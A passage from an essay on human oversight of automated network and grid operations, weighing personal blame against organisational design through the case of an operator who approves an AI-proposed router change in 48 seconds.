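Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that blame is useful. When no specific person will answer for a failure, nobody has a strong reason to pay for preventing it. A person who knows she will have to explain an outage asks for better displays, more staff and regular drills, and she has a good argument in budget discussions. Removing her name from the approval log would protect her from unfair blame, but it might also stop the employee with the most interest in making the automation safe from asking for these improvements.

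The history of the North American grid gives this reply some support. The 2003 task force criticised companies by name for specific failures and recommended stronger training and certification. FERC, the American federal energy regulator, cited those findings when it made training standards mandatory. Companies then had to pay for operator training.

But the companies bore the responsibility that produced this spending. FirstEnergy's operators already had authority in 2003, and it had not brought them better training or tools. The reply works when the person who answers for a failure also controls the money. It works badly for an operator, who can refuse a proposal but cannot buy a better screen or hire a colleague. If she refuses everything she has no time to check in protest, her employer may decide that she is the problem.

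A company could divide responsibility to match what each person controls. A named executive would answer for how many proposals each operator receives, what the screen shows and whether the override works. The operator would answer for her decisions within those conditions. She would also need a way to record that the conditions were inadequate, such as a button marked "not enough time to judge". The executive would have to see how often she pressed it.

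### A change approved in 48 seconds

The operator in the earlier example has 48 seconds for each of 600 proposals in a shift. One proposal would move all of a city's traffic to a second router and restart the first. According to the summary, the second router has enough capacity, but the forecast, one click away, shows that it will be full within the hour. She reads the summary and accepts the change, and the city loses service.

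The tracking condition depends on whether different facts would have led to a different outcome. She accepted the change when the forecast showed no room, and she would also have accepted it if the forecast had shown plenty. Her approval therefore did not track the fact that mattered most. It might have tracked a fact in the summary. For example, she might well have refused if the summary had named a hospital that would lose its connection. A preset limit that rejected any move beyond the forecast capacity would have tracked that capacity without her involvement.

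The tracing condition requires one person who has both understanding and accountability. The operator knows her name is on the approval, but 48 seconds is too short to understand this change. The supplier's engineers understand how the software writes its summaries, but assume that checking them is the customer's job. The manager who set the number of proposals knows how little time each one gets, but considers that a staffing matter. If nobody else has both understanding and accountability, the change failed the condition even though the operator approved it.

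The legal texts would not settle the case. The software probably counts as network optimisation, so Article 14 would not apply. If it did apply, a regulator could argue that 48 seconds is not the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act sets no minimum time. The logs might be the best evidence, if they record when each proposal opened and closed. Six months of approvals averaging 40 seconds would show that the fault lay in how the company had designed the job.

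The operator would bear some responsibility under different circumstances. If the summary had included a plain warning that the second router was nearly full, 48 seconds would have been enough to refuse, and it would be fair to ask her why she did not. The same question would be fair if she had been sent only 30 proposals that day, with 16 minutes for each, and had never opened the forecast.

A better tool could help her even when time is short. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission company. It shows operators evidence for and against several possible actions instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. In the router case, she could have read "full within the hour" beside the option to move all the traffic before deciding. The company would have to test whether she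 would have used it at the six-hundredth proposal of the shift.
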